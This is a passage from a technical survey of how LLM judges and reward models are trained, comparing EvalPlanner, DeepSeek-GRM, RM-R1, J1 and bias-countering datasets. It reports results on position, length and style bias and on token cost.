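For DPO, developers collect the judgments before a round of training. GRPO samples new judgments as the judge changes during training, so training targets the judge's current mistakes.

### What the judges write

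The three best-known designs of early 2025 differ mainly in what the judge produces before its verdict.

| Judge | Written before the verdict | Verdict | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | A plan for the evaluation, then its execution | The better of two answers | SFT, then two rounds of DPO |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Principles, then a critique of each answer | A score from 1 to 10 for each answer | SFT on filtered judgments, then GRPO |
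| RM-R1 | A weighted rubric or its own solution, then a comparison | The better of two answers | SFT on judgments from stronger models, then GRPO |

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalPlanner. To create the first training examples, a model writes an evaluation plan after reading only the instruction, so that the answers cannot influence the criteria. It then reads both answers and carries out the plan. In one example, the instruction asks for a restaurant's name and type. The model plans to check that both are present and accurate, and that nothing else is included. It then chooses answer B because answer A adds a location and a price range.

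For each pair of answers, Saha and colleagues sample five plans and eight executions of each plan, four with the answers in each order. They sort the resulting 40 judgments by verdict and combine them into DPO pairs. They define each pair as a right and a wrong judgment that share the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the DPO loss and the pairs directly train only the execution and verdict. The finished judge also has both answers in its prompt when it writes a plan. It has learned from examples to plan without regard to them, but nothing prevents it from using them.

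*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for judging each question, then critiques the answers and scores each one. It can score one answer or many. During GRPO training, its reward is +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score, with no tie for first place, and −1 otherwise.

The principles have to be good to help much. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with principles that had already led to the right verdict. Selecting those principles required knowing the right verdicts, which a judge in real use doesn't, so the last figure shows what good principles could achieve. After training, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9% across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles.

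Liu and colleagues use more computation by sampling several judgments and adding up each answer's scores. If three judgments give one answer 8, 6 and 9 and the other 7, 7 and 6, the totals are 23 and 20. They shuffle the order of the answers before each judgment. They also train a scalar reward model to recognise unreliable judgments, which they leave out of the total.

RM-R1 first classifies the question as chat or reasoning. For a chat question, it writes a rubric with percentage weights and a justification. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself, then compares both answers with its solution. No program adds up the weighted marks, so the rubric affects the verdict only by being in the judge's context when it generates the verdict.

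Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this method on a 32-billion-parameter model with RewardBench. Accuracy was 85.8% before training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning with a plain prompt. Adding rubrics and the classification step raised it to 90.8%, and training the model to imitate stronger models before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, though it produced most of the gain here.

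J1 received less instruction about what to write, but Whitehouse and colleagues observed that it still learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answers and recheck the answers for mistakes. These steps resemble those the other recipes prescribe. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes explicit criteria as a recent trend in generative reward modelling, with the criteria coming from people, another model or the judge.

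### Why reasoning might reduce bias

A language model's verdict depends on the text before it. If that text includes a correct worked solution, the judge can check each answer against it as well as compare the answers with each other. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers when it solved the problem first, and RM-R1 includes this step in its training. Writing out criteria could similarly reduce the influence of style, because a judge that has just given accuracy the largest weight may be less likely to favor an answer for its headings.

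Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One is a long, tidy list that includes some symptoms not typical of the disease. A judge trained only with reinforcement learning judged it comprehensive and well organised and preferred it. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, identified the doubtful symptoms and chose the other answer. The researchers attribute RM-R1's choice to the examples from stronger models that it had been trained to imitate. Both judges were trained with rewards for the right verdict, so this reward alone was not enough to produce the better judgment.

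As with other fine-tuned judges, winners checked by a program and pairs shown in both orders help too.

Sampling several judgments averages out noise but not bias. Position bias is an exception if the answers are shuffled, as in DeepSeek-GRM, because each answer then benefits from the favoured slot about equally often. Liu and colleagues say that their judge has "significantly less biases" than scalar models, but they mean that it performs more evenly across benchmarks, not that it has less position, length or style bias.

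### Why the reward may not remove it

The reward depends only on the verdict, as do the filters that sort judgments for SFT and DPO. A judgment that picks 408 for its neater layout therefore gets the same reward as one that identifies the mistake in 388.

Over many examples, training reinforces a shortcut that predicts the winner better than chance, but not pure guessing, which is wrong as often as it is right. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the training pairs, and the judge gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Always picking the longer answer then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Checking the working might earn 0.8 on easy problems, so training would favour checking there. On problems too hard for the judge to check, picking the longer answer still earns 0.2, while trying to check averages zero. A judge trained this way could therefore keep its length bias on the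 problems where errors are hardest to see.

Preference data do contain such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a popular training set, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker. The researchers removed that part of the data, but a weaker pattern, such as longer answers winning slightly more often, is harder to spot and remove.

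Training on stronger models' reasoning does not fully solve the problem either. About a quarter of the judgments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for RM-R1 were wrong, and the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the correct verdicts and had it rewrite those judgments. Liu and colleagues found shortcuts in some critiques written with such a hint, especially on reasoning tasks.

The written reasoning may also have little influence on the score. Liu and colleagues tested CLoud, a hybrid model that writes a critique and then uses an added output layer to compute a score. Averaging eight samples improved CLoud by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM, because CLoud's scores barely changed even when its critiques changed a lot.

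*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a related failure by asking judges to solve problems and then compare answers to the same problems. The judges chose the wrong answer on 14 to 37% of the problems they had solved correctly. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone narrowed this gap between solving and judging by 6.9%, while basing half the reward on the solution the judge wrote before its verdict narrowed it by 16.2%.

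This remedy works best where a program can check the solution. For creative writing and similar tasks, Sun and colleagues use a scalar reward model to assess what the judge wrote. Any length or style bias in that model can therefore enter the training.

### The cost in tokens

A scalar reward model reads the answer and generates no tokens. The simplest generative verifier needs the probability of one token. A judgment with reasoning takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, which the model has to generate one after another. If each rationale is 500 tokens long, a verifier that averages scores over 32 rationales generates 16,000 tokens to score one answer.

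RM-R1 may write up to 8,192 tokens per judgment. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter version with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and found that accuracy rose with the limit. GRPO multiplies the computation needed for training, because RM-R1 writes seven judgments for each of about 64,000 pairs, or nearly 450,000 in one pass through the data.

Sampling more judgments brings diminishing returns. DeepSeek-GRM's overall score rose from 67.9% with one sampled judgment to 70.6% with eight, but only to 71.0% with 32. J1 gained at most 1.5 points from 32 samples. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. On 300 items from RewardBench, Liu and colleagues found that the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a smaller judge trained with only the supervised fine-tuning stage of their recipe.

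Parallel sampling reduces waiting time, but total computation still grows with every sample. Liu and colleagues concede that generative reward models are far less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning, where a policy may produce millions of answers that each need a score. The choice of starting model can also add computation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that training a generative reward model failed with the Llama model that had worked for the scalar one, and succeeded only after a switch to a model that already reasoned before answering.

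## Does training remove position bias?

Training reduces position bias but does not remove it. On the hard pairs in *JudgeBench*, the most consistent trained judges still change their verdict on about one pair in six when the answers are swapped, and many do so on one in four. Developers can also address the bias without training, by having the judge compare every pair in both orders or score each answer on its own.

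### Judging both orders

The standard defence against position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. This requires twice as many judgments and leaves many pairs undecided when the judge is weak. Developers then record a tie or give each answer half a point. Whitehouse and colleagues built the smaller J1 judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Before training, that model changed its verdict with the order on 44.1% of the pairs in PPE Correctness and was right in both orders on 30.2%. When its verdict was the same in both orders, it was right only about 54% of the time (30.2 / 55.9). Judging in both orders cancels the bias, but it can't make the model better at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

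Averaging the two orders also makes real preferences look smaller. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined whether a panel of judges favoured particular model families and found that 55.4% of pairs had a different winner when the order was swapped. Among the pairs with the same winner in both orders, the measured preference was roughly three times as large.

Gemma, one member of the panel, had a flip rate of 79%, which is too high to be noise alone. If a judge has a stable preference and picks its preferred answer with probability p whatever the order, it names different winners when the order is swapped with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, that probability is q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. By this second model, Gemma picked the first slot in about 88% of its choices. Llama and Qwen had flip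 rates below 50%, and the rate alone can't distinguish noise from a mild position bias in that range.

Developers may not need to judge every pair in both orders. *DIAL* (2026) estimates how strongly each judge favours one position and corrects for it, using a small set of human verdicts. In one test it used swapped judgments for only 5% of pairs. Its results stayed stable even when the researchers added artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content.

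Some current models also have less position bias to correct. On the summaries in *BayesJudge*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 cases, compared with 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### How J1 trains against the bias

J1 was trained with GRPO on its 22,000 synthetic pairs, with five sampled judgments per prompt. The prompt included an instruction to avoid position bias.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared four ways of training the 8-billion-parameter judge:

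- The single-order version saw each pair in one random order and earned 1 for a correct verdict.
- The both-order version saw each pair in both orders within the same training batch and earned the same reward for each verdict. The main J1 models use this recipe.
- The consistency version earned 1 only if it picked the better answer in both orders.
- The pointwise version scored one answer at a time from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. It earned 1 if the better answer in a pair got the higher score, so the training needed no human scores.

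The consistency reward changes which strategies score well when the judge can't tell which answer is better. Always picking the first slot gets half of the ordinary reward but none of the consistency reward. Guessing at random each time gets a quarter of the consistency reward. Any rule that ignores order, such as always picking the longer answer, gets about half of it, even if length has nothing to do with quality on those pairs. The reward therefore encourages the judge to settle on a stable rule, whether or not it is a good one.

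### J1's results

The table gives the 8-billion-parameter judges' results on PPE Correctness, in percent. For the pointwise judges, "right" means the better answer got the higher score, and the last column gives half credit for a tie.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips or ties | Remaining pairs | Average single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 25.7 | 54.4 |
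| Pairwise, single-order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| Pairwise, both-order | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 58.8 |
| Pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 58.3 |
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 | 36.8 | 58.5 |

The version trained on each pair in one random order flipped just as often here as the version trained on both orders, so the fall from 44.1% came from training with randomly ordered answers, not from the second copy of each pair. But on *JudgeBench*, the both-order version flipped less, on 27.7% of pairs against 32.9% for the single-order version. Swapped copies had also helped JudgeLM, though less once it had plenty of training data.

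*JudgeBench* results are much noisier than PPE Correctness results, because the test used only 350 pairs, compared with 12,700. Another J1 experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. It added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which should make no difference because GRPO's formula cancels it out, but position-consistent accuracy on *JudgeBench* still rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. The consistency reward raised it barely more, to 45.4%.

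*JudgeBench* shows that the remaining flips still favour one slot. A judge with no position bias should score about the same in both orders, but the untrained model was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. The both-order version scored 63.1% and 51.4%, while the consistency version scored 52.3% and 64.6%, reversing the bias. Training roughly halved the gap, but which slot the judge favoured depended on the recipe.

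A bigger model flips less often. The 70-billion-parameter J1, trained on both orders without the consistency reward, flipped on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs and was right in both orders on 61.2%. Part of this follows from its accuracy alone, because with two options the flip rate can't exceed 2 × (1 − average accuracy), a special case of the cap that *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applies to multiple-choice tests. The 70B judge's flip rate was 40% of the maximum for its accuracy, compared with 45% for the 8B judge trained the same way and 34% for the 8B judge with the consistency reward. By this measure, the reward reduced order sensitivity more than size did.

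### More stable or more accurate?

Position-consistent accuracy can rise because the judge gets better at telling answers apart, or because it changes its verdict less often when their order is swapped. The accuracy identity separates the two effects. It gives a single-verdict accuracy of 43.9 + ½ × 28.7 = 58.3% for the consistency version, while the both-order version averaged 58.8% in direct measurement. The consistency reward therefore added 4.8 points of position-consistent accuracy without making single verdicts more accurate.

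Under the consistency reward, the judge's verdict stopped flipping with answer order on about eight out of 100 pairs. The judge became right in both orders on roughly five of these and wrong in both orders on roughly three.

The same holds for the pointwise judge. With half credit for ties, it scores 53.8 + ½ × 9.4 = 58.5%, level with the pairwise versions, and it gives the wrong answer a higher score on 36.8% of pairs. It leads by ten points or more on position-consistent accuracy because it rarely ties, while a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders. Even the untrained model reached 42.9% on that measure when asked for scores, almost as high as the best pairwise judge after training.

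Ordinary training improved discrimination, raising average single-order accuracy from 54.4% to about 58%. The additional gains were nearly all in stability.

The identity doesn't fit every row exactly. It gives 52.3% for the untrained pairwise model, but the measured average is 54.4%. For the both-order version, it gives 57.5%. If a program could read some verdicts in only one of the two orders, that would cause a gap in this direction, but Whitehouse and colleagues don't explain the gap.

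### Results from other judges

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a different judge, with a larger drop in flips. The team took CompassJudger-7B, a model already trained to judge, and trained it further on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to reasoning problems.

Xu and colleagues' method addresses a weakness of GRPO. Suppose a judge always picks the first slot. If each order forms its own group, every judgment gets a reward of 1 when the better answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. The rewards within each group are identical, so all advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from a pair on which it is completely biased. Xu and colleagues sampled 16 judgments in each order and also compared all 32 with each other. Across the 32, the mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 when the better answer is first and −1 when it is second.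 Training now discourages the judge from picking the first slot when the better answer is second.

They add this pooled advantage to the one computed within each order. The pooled advantage alone gave almost no improvement.

The next table shows their results on *JudgeBench*, in percent. The last column comes from the accuracy identity.

| Training | Right in both orders | Flips | Average single-order accuracy |
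|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond CompassJudger-7B | 49.1 | 31.1 | 64.7 |
| GRPO, winners balanced across slots | 52.0 | 26.6 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.7 | 22.3 | 62.9 |
| GRPO, both orders pooled | 56.9 | 18.9 | 66.3 |

On a larger benchmark of 1,483 reasoning pairs, pooling the two answer orders in training cut flips, where the verdict changes when the answers are swapped, from 31.4% to 19.5%, but raised single-order accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.8%. Treating the two orders as separate examples took twice as much training time as pooling them.

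Not all training reduces position bias. When Xu and colleagues used SFT on a larger Llama model's judgments of the same pairs, the flip rate on *JudgeBench* rose from 31% to 37%. DPO left it almost unchanged.

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found position bias in several specialised judges, which it tested on 620 *JudgeBench* pairs. Skywork-Critic-70B flipped its verdict on 21% of the pairs, CompassJudger2-7B on 25% and the 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught Evaluator on 30%. Llama-3.3-70B, which had no training as a judge, flipped on 31%.

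Their own 14-billion-parameter judge, which learned to write out a discussion between several evaluators before its verdict, flipped on 17%, and on 16% after extra training for the benchmark's subject matter. Unlike J1's consistency version, it was also much more accurate than its rivals, with 74.5% in a single order against 65.8% for Skywork-Critic. This is the best evidence that a judge can improve in both consistency and accuracy. But on RM-Bench, the same judge's reported accuracy in both orders is higher than its accuracy in one, which is impossible if both figures come from the same verdicts.

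*ConsistRM* (2026) used a judge's consistency to improve the judge's training labels. Position-consistent accuracy rose by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a standard recipe. *MJ1* (2026) extended J1's idea to judges that also handle images, rewarding them separately for a correct verdict and for staying consistent when the order of the answers is swapped.

The evidence that randomising response order during training removes position bias is weaker than it looks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used random ordering to train a judge, Rubric-ARM. Its accuracy differed between the two orders by an average of 1.3 points across six tests. On one of those tests, RRM-7B, an older reasoning judge, scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, so its verdict must have flipped with the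 order on at least 46% of the pairs. The researchers credit random ordering for Rubric-ARM's result, but a related judge trained only with supervised fine-tuning already had a gap of 2.5 points. A small gap also doesn't rule out frequent flips, because flips towards the first response and flips towards the second cancel out.

### Does stability matter?

A judge's stability across answer orders adds little when the goal is to rank systems. If a developer compares two chatbots on 1,000 questions and randomises the answer order, each chatbot gets the favoured slot about half the time. The share of correct verdicts then depends only on the judge's average single-order accuracy, so J1's both-order and consistency versions would do about equally well.

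If the developer judges each pair in both orders and counts flipped verdicts as ties, the consistency version decides 71 of 100 pairs and the other version decides 63. Those verdicts are right about 62% of the time for both versions.

A judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders, and swapping the answers won't reveal the mistake. A verdict that changes with the order is a useful warning that the judge is unsure, especially since the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on mathematical proofs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.4% of pairs and never chose the correct proof in both.

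Stability matters more when the verdicts serve as rewards. If a judge compares each of a policy's answers with a reference answer, always shown second, and picks the first slot regardless of content, every answer gets the same reward and GRPO has no learning signal. Randomising the order avoids this, but then the same answer can get 1 or 0 by chance. A more stable judge reduces both problems without having to judge each pair in both orders.

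Developers can get much the same benefit from a judge that is sensitive to answer order by running it twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Rubric-ARM does this even though its judge resists order effects. It averages the two verdicts, so an answer earns 0, ½ or 1. To train a policy with DPO, it instead keeps only the pairs on which both verdicts agree.

In one respect, position bias is a fairly harmless flaw in a reward. A policy can't choose where its answer appears, so it can't learn to exploit the bias. But it can learn to write longer answers, so a judge with a stable length bias in place of position bias would be worse to train against.

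### What pointwise scoring loses

Of these remedies, only scoring each answer separately prevents answer order from affecting the score by design. However, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order of criteria in a rubric can still affect it.

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it can't compare them directly. If one answer is 408 and the other is 388, a pairwise judge can detect the disagreement and look for the step where they diverge, while a pointwise judge has to detect the error from one answer alone. Whitehouse and colleagues found that J1's pointwise scores for better and worse answers were closer together than the scores from a pairwise version.

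Pointwise judges fall furthest behind pairwise judges on subjective questions. PPE Preference contains people's choices between chatbot answers. The 8B pointwise judge matched those choices 54.9% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the pairwise judge. At 70B, the figures were 50.6% and 66.3%.

Much of this gap probably comes from ties, which count as errors. Averaging several sampled scores for each answer makes exact ties less likely, and when Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32, the pointwise judges rose to 60.1% and 65.1%. On PPE Correctness, the 8B judge rose from 53.8% to 60.7%.

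Averaging over many samples removes pointwise scoring's main advantage, which is that it uses fewer tokens. J1 writes about 500 tokens for a pairwise judgment and 300 to 400 for a pointwise one. Ranking ten answers takes ten pointwise judgments, or at most 4,000 tokens, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 judgments and 45,000 tokens. With 32 samples per answer, the pointwise judge writes about 96,000 to 128,000 tokens.

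## Does training remove length and style bias?

Training can more than halve a judge's sensitivity to features such as length, formatting and tone if the data include pairs built to counter them. It helps much less with features the data don't cover, and some trained reward models now give correct answers lower scores for being long.

### How judges learn the shortcut

In most preference data, the preferred answer is more often the longer one. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, compared answer lengths in the training sets of several judges and found this pattern in most of them. They suggest GPT-4 is the cause, because it wrote most of the preferred answers and tends to write long ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also found that stylistic features coincide with human preferences in a reward model's training data.

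The usual remedy is to add training pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge favors, such as length or a polished style. If the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 pairs, adding 200 in which it loses lowers its share of wins to half, so length alone no longer predicts the winner. Adding 600 instead lowers its share to 600 of 1,600, so the shorter answer usually wins. A judge also uses other evidence, so the right number of pairs can't be calculated this simply, but adding too many could make it favor shorter answers.

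### OffsetBias

Park and colleagues studied the mistakes of six judges on existing benchmarks, guessed what had made each wrong answer attractive, and tested the guesses on new examples. They settled on six biases. One is length bias, and the others are:

- Concreteness bias is a preference for citations, numbers and technical terms.
- Empty reference bias occurs when a request refers to a missing text, such as an article to summarise. The judge prefers an answer that invents the text to one that asks for it.
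- Content continuation bias is a preference for an answer that continues the supplied text instead of doing the task.
- Nested instruction bias is a preference for answering a question inside the supplied text instead of the user's actual request.
- Familiar knowledge bias is a preference for a commonly known statement over one that fits the request.

Only length and concreteness bias concern length or style. The others are closer to misreading the task.

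The researchers wrote EvalBiasBench, a test of 80 answer pairs, and showed each pair in both orders. Except in the length tests, they kept the longer answer under twice the length of the shorter one, because an earlier judge's accuracy had dropped beyond that ratio.

In the first attempt to create training data, GPT-4 wrote wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but it struggled to make them difficult enough. Two other methods worked better. In one, which resembled *Self-Taught Evaluators*, GPT-4 produced the bad answer by answering an altered question, and a weaker model or an existing dataset supplied the good answer. For example, a request for ten ways to save energy was paired with a plain list of correct suggestions and a longer, more detailed list of ways to save water. In the other, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a plausible answer with a deliberate fault, such as a guide to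 opening an online shop that said a physical shop was required.

Park and colleagues discarded pairs that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. This filter and quality checks together removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 268,000 ordinary preference examples, with and without the new pairs. They also trained a scalar reward model on data that included the new pairs and merged its weights with those of an existing reward model. The table gives percentage accuracy on EvalBiasBench, where guessing would score 50.

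| Bias type (number of pairs) | Llama judge, untrained | Ordinary data | OffsetBias added | Reward model, original | OffsetBias added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (17) | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 41.2 | 82.4 |
| Concreteness (14) | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| Empty reference (13) | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Content continuation (12) | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Nested instruction (12) | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
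| Familiar knowledge (12) | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 58.3 |
| All (80) | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 77.5 |

Ordinary training produced most of the Llama judge's improvement on length. This fits poorly with the theory that ordinary data teach length bias, though the same training may also have made the judge better at spotting errors. The new pairs added 8.8 points, or only three more correct verdicts out of 34. They helped most with empty references.

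The reward model improved more on length, from 7 to 14 of 17 pairs, but fell from 11 to 7 of 12 pairs on familiar knowledge. With so few pairs of each type, the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

On LLMBar, where first-generation judges had scored below chance, training on the new pairs raised the Llama judge's average accuracy from 63.7% to 76.3%. Much of this gain depended on the off-topic pairs, which were made in a similar way to part of LLMBar.

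### A wider set of biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate bias from ordinary error. A judge is biased if an irrelevant feature changes its verdict, whereas a judge that overlooks a mistake or misunderstands an idiom has made an error. By this definition, familiar knowledge bias is an error. They list twelve biases in four groups:

| Group | Biases |
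|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, citations, formatting, confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone, concrete detail |
| Context | A claim that most people prefer one answer; a "wait, let me think" inserted between the answers |
| Presentation | Position |
| Diversity | Mentions of gender or race |

Their test, JudgeBiasBench, starts with 500 human-labelled pairs of answers for each bias. For superficial features, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. For example, if the better answer is 408 and the worse one is 388, it might remove bold headings from the first and add them to the second.

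A rewrite can accidentally make the worse answer the better one, so Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and kept only those where its verdict matched the original human label. This left 291 of the 500 length pairs. Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

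BSR = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / all verdicts that were correct before it

If a judge gets 80 original pairs right and then gets 12 of those wrong, its BSR is 12 / 80 = 15%.

The BSR for length bias was 59.1% for JudgeLM-7B and 73.8% for Auto-J, but 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a prompted judge. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than fine-tuned judges. However, the fine-tuned judges were much smaller, and several were built on older models. Selene, a newer judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, had an overall BSR of 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size.

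BSR also overstates the harm because it ignores wrong verdicts that become right. For the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 288 correct verdicts became wrong and 243 wrong ones became right. Its BSR was 11.4%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

### Training against the twelve biases

To create training data, Zhou and colleagues kept the better answer from an existing preference pair and had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with subtle errors and a prominent superficial feature. They made context examples by changing the prompt and position examples by changing the order of the answers.

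GPT-4o then checked whether the original answer was still better, and the 11.9% of examples that failed this check were removed. In one of them, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and the answer meant to be worse had become a useful, well-organised guide to debating. GPT-4o was checking its own work, but a second model, Qwen3-235B, made the same decision in 83.7% of cases.

Judges that write out their verdicts were first trained with a short SFT stage on 100 examples per bias, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They were then trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the right verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted one. SFT alone barely changed the BSR of Qwen2.5-7B, from 26.9% to 26.4%. GRPO alone lowered it to 12.7%, and the two stages together lowered it to 10.8%.

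Scalar reward models learned from a contrastive loss, which compares the better answer with several worse ones at once. If s⁺ is the score of the better answer, s⁻ that of the original worse answer and s̃ᵢ that of each altered one, then

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ) ) ]

With τ at 0.5, the loss is 0.05 if the better answer scores 2.0 and the original worse one scores 0.5. Adding an altered answer that scores 1.8 raises the loss to 0.54, so training concentrates on this high-scoring wrong answer.

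The next table gives the main results in percent. Hinge loss, the baseline loss for scalar models, is zero once the better answer's score leads by a fixed margin. On *JudgeBench* and RM-Bench, verdict-writing judges got credit only if they picked the better answer in both orders, so their scores there are not comparable with those of scalar models.

| Model and training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | BSR | *JudgeBench* | RM-Bench |
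|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen judge, ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen judge, altered pairs added | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen scalar, ordinary pairs, hinge | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen scalar, altered pairs added, hinge | 75.9 | 77.7 | 14.4 | 63.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen scalar, altered pairs added, contrastive | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
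| Llama scalar, ordinary pairs, hinge | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama scalar, altered pairs added, contrastive | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 | 70.1 |

Training on the altered pairs roughly halved BSR for the verdict-writing judge and cut it by more than half for the scalar models. Zhou and colleagues report these figures as averages over all the biases, so the improvement on length alone is unknown. For the scalar models, about four-fifths of the test pairs concern superficial features, including length.

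Training had small, mixed effects on general accuracy. On *JudgeBench*, the verdict-writing judge lost 3.7 points, while the Qwen scalar model gained 2.2 with the hinge loss and lost 2.6 with the contrastive loss. The hinge loss still achieved most of the contrastive loss's reduction in BSR, so the data mattered more than the choice of loss.

A larger share of altered pairs did not help the verdict-writing judge. Its BSR was 10.8% with one altered pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers, its BSR was 11.9%, and its accuracy on RMB, another preference benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

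### Style resistance on RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives each correct and incorrect answer in three forms: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. It compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons per question. Three of these are "hard" because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In one example, a reward model gave a correct description of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model in 2024, judged 70.1% of comparisons correctly overall but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is below chance.

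Ordinary training raised the Qwen judge's overall RM-Bench score from 45.8% to 61.8%, and the altered pairs then lowered it slightly. The same pairs raised the scalar models' scores by 1 to 3 points. Zhou and colleagues report only the overall score, which is a poor measure of style resistance because it averages results on easy, matched and hard comparisons. A judge that scores 90% on easy comparisons, 70% on matched ones and 50% on hard ones has the same average as one that scores 70% on all three, but only the second is unaffected by style.

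### Cheaper corrections

Developers can also try to reduce bias through the prompt. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine such strategies on five general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier. He used pairs of answers that should tie and a signed bias score:

b = share of verdicts for the answer with the feature − share for the other answer

If a judge picks the Markdown version in 80 of 100 pairs, picks the plain version in 10 and calls a tie in 10, b is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70. A negative b means the judge picks the version without the feature more often.

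The Markdown test used 50 pairs, each shown in both orders. The length test used another 50, in which one answer was typically an expanded version of the other. A further 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. In these pairs the longer answer was better, and all five judges usually chose it. The table gives the bias scores with a plain prompt and with an instruction to reason step by step first.

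| Judge | Markdown, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

Reasoning before judging lowered the Markdown score to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude, but no strategy reduced length bias in all the models.

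The judges' preference for Markdown may be partly justified. It was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where headings and lists can help a reader, and weakest for creative writing. In a check on 30 pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

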